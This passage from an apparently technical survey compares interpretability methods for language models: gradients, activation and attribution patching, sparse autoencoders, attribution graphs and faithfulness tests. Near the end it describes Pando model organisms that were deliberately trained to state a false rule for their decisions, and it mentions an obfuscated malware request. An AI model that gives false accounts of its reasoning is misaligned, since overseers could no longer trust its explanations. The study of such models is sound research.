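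The times are for the unfiltered methods, and filtering adds very little time. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the input, was already good and didn't benefit from filtering. RISE still had the highest score, but took about 800 times as long as saliency.

Some improvement was likely, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximized the score they report. A second score, which measures whether attributions match the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues also suggest that black-box methods may do well on these tests partly because both the methods and the tests remove pixels. A different experiment gives better evidence that the fine patterns are noise, because the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to an image nearly as well as the original gradient did. Filtering had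 less effect on vision transformers, a newer type of image model, so their gradients may have other problems.

### Words have no small changes

A language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token. Backpropagation gives a rate of change for each number, and someone has to combine a token's 4,096 rates into one score.

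Suppose a token's embedding is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient of the output with respect to it is $(0.3, 0.6)$. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.6 = 0$, so the token seems irrelevant. Another common score, the length of the gradient, is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.67$, which may rank the token among the most important in the text. Gradient times input measures how the output responds when the embedding shrinks slightly towards zero, while the length measures how sensitive the output is to the most effective small change in any direction.

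Neither change produces another word. Replacing "refused" with "approved" makes the embedding jump from one point to another. The gradient can still be used to estimate the result, by multiplying each number's change by its rate and adding up the products. After one backward pass, this estimate can be computed for every word in the vocabulary without running the model again. But it assumes that the rates stay the same over the whole jump. In the refund text, all the rates are 0, so the estimated output after deleting both requests is still 1, while the true output is 0.

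Integrated gradients covers the whole path from a baseline to the input, but most points on that path, including the usual baseline of all zeros, don't correspond to any word. Hase and his co-authors found that language models handle zeroed embeddings worse than a mask token. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) acknowledge a related weakness in their own tests, which set random tokens' embeddings to zero and so may give the model inputs unlike any natural text.

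### Speed and faithfulness on a language model

Huang and Chan also timed several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using one graphics card and IMDb film reviews that the model had to label as positive or negative. To test the explanations, they removed tokens from the highest score down, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded how often the label changed; a higher rate is better. The last column gives results for the same test on BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions about short passages.

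| Method | Seconds per review | Label changes, IMDb | Label changes, BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.168 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 0.169 | 0.285 |
| Token replacement (ReAGent) | 17.5 | 0.182 | 0.230 |
| Value zeroing | 45.2 | 0.262 | 0.249 |
| Random scores | – | 0.177 | 0.229 |

ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model and records how the output changes. Huang and Chan reduced its settings to reduce the computation, so its normal version would take longer. *Value zeroing* blanks out each token's contribution to the model's attention layers in turn and measures the effect. It needs access to the internals but was still the slowest method, because it runs the model again for each token. Saliency is fast because one backward pass covers all the tokens, and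 integrated gradients takes about ten times as long because it repeats that pass at 16 points. Access to internals saves time only if a method uses it to reduce the number of passes.

The faster methods were not consistently more or less faithful than the slower ones. Both gradient methods did slightly worse than random scores on film reviews but were the best in the table on BoolQ, where attention weights were barely better than random. Saturation may explain part of the difference, since a long review often repeats its verdict, much as the refund text repeats its request. But integrated gradients should be less affected by saturation than saliency is, and it did no better on the reviews.

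The results also depend on the type of test. When Huang and Chan added tokens to an empty review instead of removing them, both gradient methods clearly beat random scores. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they used a test that blanks out tokens at random, with important tokens more likely to be blanked out. Saliency averaged 0.385 over five datasets, compared with 0.377 for random scores and 0.366 for integrated gradients.

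For models that reason about images, Kang and colleagues found gradients more faithful than attention weights. They scored each method by how well its attributions predicted the effect of hiding regions of the image. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gradients scored 0.64, attention weights 0.40 and random values 0.31. Their own method scored 0.72 and took only 0.024 seconds per ten tokens. They trained it for about four and a half hours on 2,000 examples to learn which attention weights predict the effect of hiding a region. The model had answered all of these examples correctly, so the method may be less reliable for the wrong answers that people most want explained.

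Suppose the bank runs an open model on its own computers and uses integrated gradients with 16 steps to score the 50 sentences of a loan application. At four runs per gradient, this takes at most 64 runs. The bank can then check the result as it would check the model's stated reasons, by removing the highest-scoring sentences and then keeping only those. Because the bank can read the probability of the original letter, this check takes two more runs instead of 40 new letters. The total is 66 runs, compared with the 1,000 the bank might have used for random masks.

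## Explaining a behaviour with activations

Suppose the bank's 66 runs show that the refusal depended mainly on a sentence about two missed payments. The runs don't show how the model used that sentence. It might have used the missed payments to estimate the applicant's risk and then weighed that against income, or it might have reacted to the wording itself. If both processes gave the same outputs for every application, no number of queries could tell them apart. Someone with white-box access can change one of the model's intermediate results and see whether the decision changes.

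### Activation patching

Language models are built mostly from attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. The *heads* of an attention layer copy information from one position in the text to another, and the *neurons* of an MLP layer process each position separately. Heads, neurons and whole layers can all serve as *components*, the parts of the model whose effects researchers want to measure.

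*Activation patching* gives a component the activation it had on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two short prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. The later layers continue from the new value.
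4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris", for example by the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

If the answer changes to "Paris", that one activation carries enough information to change it. If the answer stays the same, the information may be elsewhere, or several components may be needed together to change the answer.

Researchers call the prompt with the behaviour of interest the *clean* prompt and the other one the *contrasting* prompt. The example inserts a clean activation into the contrasting run, which is called *denoising*. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, do the reverse, *noising*, and define the effect of component $i$ as

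$$\Delta_i = M(x \mid a_i \leftarrow a_i') - M(x),$$

where $M$ is the score, $x$ is the clean prompt, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the component's activations on the clean and contrasting prompts.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose the refund classifier has a separate component to detect each of the two requests, and the contrasting text is empty. Noising either detector on the full text leaves the output at 1, because the other request is enough, so both effects are 0. Denoising either one on the empty text raises the output from 0 to 1, so both effects are 1. These effects match the leave-one-out scores and the scores for adding each sentence alone, respectively. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, with any number of components from two upwards, there can be cases where patching in any one of them flips the decision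 but removing any one does not.

Patching can also put a model into a state that no input produces. On the full refund text, the program that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ has a sum of 2 and a product of 1. Replacing only the product with 0, its value on the empty text, makes the program output 2, though no text can make it output more than 1. The off-distribution problem thus applies to activations as well as inputs. Setting activations to zero makes it worse, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, describes zeroed activations as off-distribution by construction.

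A successful patch may therefore work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a known counterexample of this kind. A component with two numbers can illustrate it. The first number is 1 when a text mentions Paris and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The component is therefore $(1,0)$ for a text that mentions Paris and $(0,0)$ for one that doesn't. A researcher runs the model on the second text and patches in only the first text's position along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$, which gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, and the researcher may conclude that the model uses this direction to recognize Paris. Patching the whole component would give $(1,0)$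 and leave the output unchanged.

### The search inside the model

Each patch takes a forward pass, so the compute needed grows with the number of components times the number of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and patching each of them on 50 pairs of prompts takes 51,200 passes. There are far more neurons than heads. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. At a tenth of a second per pass, patching them all would take more than eight years.

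Even this tests only one component at a time. Finding two heads that can substitute for each other, as the two refund detectors do, may require patching pairs, and 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and $2^{1024}$ possible sets. White-box access has replaced a search over 50 sentences with a search over many more components, which again is feasible only with heuristics. One heuristic is to patch whole layers first and examine only those with an effect, but this misses components whose effects cancel within a layer, just as testing large image regions can miss patches with opposing effects.

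*Attribution patching*, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed as a faster alternative, uses a gradient to estimate all the single-component effects at once. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt, and let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that the patch would make. If $\delta$ is small, the change in the score is about

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

that is, each number's change multiplied by its rate, added up. Two forward passes give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The 51,200 patches become 100 forward and 50 backward passes.

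Attribution patching can completely miss an important component, as the refund classifier shows. Suppose one component carries both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are all the classifier uses, and the contrasting text contains neither request. The activation is $(1,1)$ and the patch changes it by $\delta = (-1,-1)$. The rates, $1-x_2$ and $1-x_1$, are both 0 on the full text, as before, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0, but the true effect is $0 - 1 = -1$.

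The missing part is the *second-order* term of the approximation, which accounts for how the rates themselves change during the patch. The matrix of those changes is the *Hessian*, $H$. Here, raising $x_2$ by some amount lowers the rate for $x_1$ by the same amount, and vice versa, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\delta = \tfrac12\times(-2) = -1.$$

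Adding this to the estimate of 0 gives $-1$, which is exact because the formula contains no higher powers. Real models contain them, so a second-order estimate still leaves some error.

### How wrong the estimates are

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and true effects for connections between components of a small model that completed Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large as they should have been. Ranking connections by these estimates was still useful for finding *circuits*, small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. On two of three tasks, keeping the connections with the largest estimates recovered the known circuit better than a much slower search that used true patching. However,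 people had identified the known circuits in earlier work, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head gives a position 99.9 per cent of its attention, and a patch lowers that position's attention score by 10 units. The true share falls to about 4 per cent. But at the starting point the share changes by only about 0.1 percentage points per unit, so the linear estimate is 98.9 per cent. Recomputing the attention shares exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, fixes this. For all the heads together, it takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

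The other cause is cancellation. If a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10 per cent gives $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This breaks up the cancellation but requires one more backward pass per layer. They also recommend checking the highest-ranked components with true patches, which removes false alarms but can't recover a component ranked too low to be checked.

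Later work suggests that correcting individual steps leaves most of the error in place. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the main error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to curvature in the patched component's own response. Across three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting a neuron's estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

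They compute the second-order term for the whole network instead. If the patch is too large for a single correction, they divide it into smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One correction | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
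| Llama-3.1-8B, which person received something | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, which year comes later | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Pythia-410M, which person received something | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The first row is the best result for Llama, an 82 per cent reduction. For factual recall the reduction is under 9 per cent, and on the small Pythia model a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The factual recall result is puzzling because enough small steps should eventually give the exact effect, by the completeness property, which integrated gradients also has. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten steps also left an error of about 41 per cent on factual recall. Either the score changes very unevenly along the path, or the estimates and the true patches differ in a way that curvature doesn't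 explain.

Compute is another difficulty. Zhang and Wang report that the single correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients applied to each head. But a correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each head, whereas a true patch takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so patching is the better choice for anyone who already suspects a particular head. Zhang and Wang also offer a reliability score to show which heads to suspect, calculated by dividing the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate. It correctly flagged a head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by true effect but only 27th by attribution patching. However, computing the score requires the second-order term, which is the part of the correction that takes the most compute.

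In October 2026 the same two researchers and a colleague published Guided-AP, a method that relies on true patches (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Many estimates on one prompt are wrong in the same direction, so Guided-AP patches a varied sample of neurons, finds the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every neuron it hasn't measured. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too low, it raises every other estimate by 0.02. It uses its remaining true patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

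With 256 true patches per 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement is mostly in the estimates for less important ones. It matters more for adding up many small effects than for finding the few neurons behind a decision.

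Guided-AP can also correct estimates of a component's average effect over many prompts, using the typical error measured on earlier prompts. For factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent compared with uncorrected attribution patching. The errors didn't carry over as well on other tasks. The correction made the averages 52 per cent worse for one model on the task of identifying who received something, and gave no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement. Where it helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements used. The correction could therefore help a bank that studies thousands of applications, but not an applicant who wants one refusal explained.

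### Learned features

Finding an important neuron doesn't show what it represents. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to a single concept.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such directions. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them 0, and then reconstructs the activation:

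$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to 0, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction. The full list of directions is called the *dictionary*. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each non-zero strength. Suppose the activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$ and the dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two directions can reconstruct the activation with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, but the third can reconstruct it alone with strength 2, which gives a smaller penalty.

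To label a feature, people read the texts on which it is strongest, and they can easily get the label wrong. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature that they had thought represented sums ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can check a feature labelled "harmful request" this completely.

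An autoencoder describes activations but not the computation that produces them. A *transcoder* is a similar network that takes an MLP layer's input and approximates the layer's output using sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLP layers with these features gives a *replacement model*, a surrogate whose parts people can try to interpret.

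For a given prompt, researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. In one example, a small 18-layer research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The resulting *attribution graph* had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing each word's first letter, and from there to features for writing "DAG". Someone who could only query the model could find out that the three words mattered, but not that separate letter features came between those words and the output.

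### The cost of a dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder for a single layer on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card. Covering a whole family of models takes far more computation. Google DeepMind (2024) produced its public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models with about 15 per cent of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B.

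Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a faster card, takes 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours (about 160 days) for one with 9 billion. The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer write to all the later ones. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders and single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion.

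A dictionary has to be trained only once, and anyone can use a published one. Each graph still takes a lot of computation, roughly one backward pass for each active feature. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 235 active features per token on average, so a 2,000-token loan application would have about 470,000. Ameisen and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from the output and following only the features with the most influence. This is a greedy search, much like those black-box methods use to choose words.

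### What the replacement model leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for the 18-layer model on varied texts, and it chose the same next token as the original on half of them. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a replacement of a 600-million-parameter model, on prompts about one kind of task. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the texts tested, and a bank would have to measure it on loan applications.

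To study one prompt, researchers add the difference between each layer's true output and its reconstruction as an *error node*, and fix the attention shares at their values from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. For the largest transcoders, the average reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent on Haiku.

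Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on important nodes. The *replacement score* is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. Ameisen and colleagues link to an example with a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), tested on 100 prompts, reached 0.902 and 0.617. So even in a good graph, more than a third of the influence may not be traceable to the prompt through features.

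The average also hides complete failures. One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones that need an explanation.

Holding the attention shares fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Similarly, a graph of the loan decision might show that the letter used information from the sentence about missed payments, but not why the model picked that sentence.

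Even features that reconstruct every activation well can give the wrong sequence of steps. Suppose the original model computes B from A, and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can have one feature that reads A and writes both B and C, so the graph shows no step from B to C. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true steps are known. It finds that the penalty for active features encourages the error, because using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Ameisen and colleagues recognize the risk. They found shorter paths with cross-layer transcoders than with single-layer ones, with an average of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 in the graphs for one prompt. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but may also mean that some real steps are missing.

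They checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses to test with interventions, but weaker evidence for a long, untested chain of steps.

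### Whether the features are real and useful

If the features an autoencoder finds are concepts that the model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the features that rarely reappeared did little harm to the reconstruction of the activations or to the model's predictions.

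Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. But the autoencoders divided this region along different directions. An explanation that names one of these features therefore depends on the seed, even if the region matters to the model's computation.

Stability also depends on how many features the autoencoder may use for each token. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 could be active, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256.

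A feature that reappears in every run may still be wrong, because all the runs could make the same mistake. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would usually count as a good result. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the common features but missed the rare ones.

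On activations from real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. A good score on these tests clearly doesn't prove that a dictionary is good. But the results don't show that trained features are no better than random ones, because one of the partly random versions could still learn a great deal. It only had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start.

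The usefulness of autoencoder features depends on the task and the alternative method. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of autoencoders for language. In one, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between average activations for different languages scored 84.5, while the same approach with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can often use a simpler method. The stronger reason to use an autoencoder is that its features can suggest concepts nobody thought of.

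### Choices that can change the explanation

With white-box access, researchers do not have to decide what should replace a missing word, but patching requires similar decisions about the model, none of which has a correct default. They must choose which components to patch, which prompt to use as a contrast, which score to measure and, for learned features, which dictionary to use.

Choosing which components to patch raises similar problems to choosing units of text. Patching a whole layer takes one run but shows little about what happens inside it, while patching single neurons can miss an effect that many neurons produce together. Patching an attention head at every token position at once also gives a different result from patching it at one position.

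The choice of contrasting prompt largely determines what the explanation covers. Replacing "two missed payments" with "no missed payments" finds components that respond to missed payments, while changing the applicant's surname finds components that respond to names. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, therefore uses two contrasts, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content. A bank that uses only a contrast that tests the cause it already suspects won't find a different cause.

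The circuit found also depends on the example prompts used in the search. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. When the model misidentified who received something, a circuit from an automated search gave the same wrong answer only 9.3 per cent of the time. Searching with 500 errors and 500 correct answers raised this to 44.2 per cent. A circuit that explains how a model usually decides may therefore fail to explain a wrongful refusal.

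An unsuitable score can make attribution patching useless. The KL divergence, a common measure of how far two sets of output probabilities differ, is 0 when they are the same and positive otherwise. It is at its minimum on the unpatched run, so its gradient there is 0 and every component gets an estimate of 0, as Syed and colleagues point out. The difference between the log-probabilities of "refuse" and "approve" avoids this problem, but it ignores everything else in the letter.

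A larger dictionary explains more of the computation but tends to divide concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became more specific as the dictionary grew. They group related features by hand, so the explanation depends partly on human judgement. McDougall and colleagues released versions of some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries trained with different random seeds, so anyone using those can check whether a feature reappears without training another dictionary.

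## Testing explanations against a known answer

Suppose the bank explains a refusal with integrated gradients, and two sentences about missed payments get the highest scores. A different baseline might have given other sentences the highest scores. The easiest way to check is to rerun the method with another baseline.

### Changing the settings

At 64 runs per explanation, trying three baselines takes 192 runs. The bank can also add up the same token scores by sentence or by paragraph without running the model again. A black-box method that uses 1,000 masks needs new queries for each size of unit, so testing three replacements, two sizes of unit and five random seeds takes 30,000 queries.

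*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) makes stability one requirement in a five-level scheme for judging explanation methods. Small, reasonable changes to the data should leave an explanation much the same, or people will draw conflicting conclusions from it. If a ranking changes, the method may be unreliable, as LIME was with too few useful masks, or the two settings may measure different things. An unchanged ranking proves little, as with repeated runs.

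Sanchez and Yu also want experts to review results blind. In a study of an inherited heart disease, researchers used a method based on random forests to find pairs of genes that might act together. Biologists judged these pairs, mixed with mid-ranked and random ones, without knowing how the method had ranked them. Blinding prevents experts from finding reasons for whatever the method produces, but the review still tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

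### Deleting the units ranked highest

A deletion test removes units from the highest-ranked down and records the output. One common score is the average drop,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(v(N) - v(N\setminus T_k)\bigr),$$

where $T_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked units. For the refund text, the ranking 1, 2, 3 gives drops of 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 2/3. The ranking 3, 1, 2 gives drops of 0, 0 and 1, for a score of 1/3. Shapley values put both requests ahead of sentence 3, so they get 2/3. Leave-one-out scores tie all three sentences, and breaking the tie at random gives 4/9 on average. The leave-one-out scores are still correct for what they measure, so a low score in this test doesn't always mean that an explanation is wrong.

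The result also depends on what replaces the deleted units. Suppose a model adds an applicant's income and savings, in thousands. The applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20, while the averages are 48 and 5.

| Deleted value | Drop when 0 replaces it | Drop when the average replaces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 50 | 2 |
| Savings | 20 | 15 |

An explanation method that replaces missing values with 0 ranks income first, and one that replaces them with averages ranks savings first. Each does better than the other when the deletion test uses the same replacement it does. The earlier test with blurred pixels probably favoured integrated gradients and GEEX for the same reason. A fair comparison needs several replacements, including some that none of the methods uses.

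Deletion can also create off-distribution inputs, so the output may drop just because the input is strange. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to address this. It deletes the highest-ranked features throughout the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is still accurate, the explanation is taken to have missed something important. On this test, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

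Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of the problem to the test. Retraining measures what information remains in the data, which may differ from what the original model used. Suppose every refund text contains both requests, and a model uses only the first. A correct explanation names sentence 1. If we delete that sentence from every text, a new model learns to use sentence 2 and is just as accurate. ROAR would count the unchanged accuracy against the correct explanation.

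Negative scores cause a less obvious error. Suppose fur counts towards both "wolf" and "dog", but more strongly towards "dog". Fur then lowers the probability of "wolf" and gets a negative score in photographs of wolves. Deleting the highest-scoring parts removes the fur from the dogs but leaves it on the wolves, so the new model can learn that fur means "wolf".

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with integrated gradients. They deleted 90 per cent of the features and retrained on the rest. Accuracy was over 20 per cent higher when they kept the features with the highest scores than when they kept those with the lowest. When they deleted the features with the largest scores regardless of sign, accuracy was 6 per cent lower than with random deletion, as expected if those features mattered.

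They recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of deleting them, and retraining only the model's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the model closer to the original, but because the last layer changes, the model being tested is still not exactly the one that made the decision.

### Randomizing the weights

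An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. The pictures produced by plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed much the same even when the upper layers were random. The guided backpropagation pictures looked convincing because they traced edges in the photograph, which don't depend on what the model has learned.

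Later work found that the test is easy to over-interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some failures came from the chosen tasks, not the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative explanations can get high scores. An explanation made of fresh random numbers, for example, scores well because it changes completely each time. They also pointed out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Strong activations from those lower layers are still likely to affect the output, so even a faithful explanation should change only partly.

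The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Running it requires changing the model's weights, which customers of a commercial API can't do. Black-box methods need the test less because they compute their scores from the model's outputs. But LIME's image regions usually follow the colours of the picture, so their outlines would look just as sensible if the model were random.

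### Planting a known rule

None of these tests includes a known correct explanation. Researchers can supply one by training a model to follow a rule they choose, and can then check whether an explanation method finds that rule.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations against known rules in 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. Each copy made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Its rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these fields. Some copies could state their true rule, some were not trained to explain themselves, and some gave a false rule based on irrelevant fields.

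A second language model received ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one explanation tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A third model used that inferred rule to predict the copy's decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that were correct.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
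| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, a relative of attribution patching that uses different rules for the backward pass, was the most useful tool when the copy's own reasons were absent or false. When those reasons were true, asking the copy for them worked best. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right fields, where it raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. Much of that gain was lost in the predictions because the second model still had to guess the thresholds, such as how low a price had to be.

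These results understate what black-box access can do, because the second model saw decisions on ten random inputs and couldn't choose its own queries. Someone who could choose might use 11 queries to test one car and then change its ten fields one at a time, which would often reveal which fields mattered for that car. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the gaps between methods narrowed when they supplied more decisions. They also tried a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent, about as well as gradients, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as seeing the gradients.

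Planting a rule can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their scores for general conversation had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. In one example, a damaged copy gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Asking a model for its reasons can't work if it has lost the ability to answer. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a gentler training method, the models that regained the most general ability also tended to become easier to explain with the *logit lens*, a white-box tool that translates an intermediate activation into the words it makes most likely.

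How researchers plant a behaviour can matter even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until each habit appeared about equally often. They applied white-box tools to the resulting models, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

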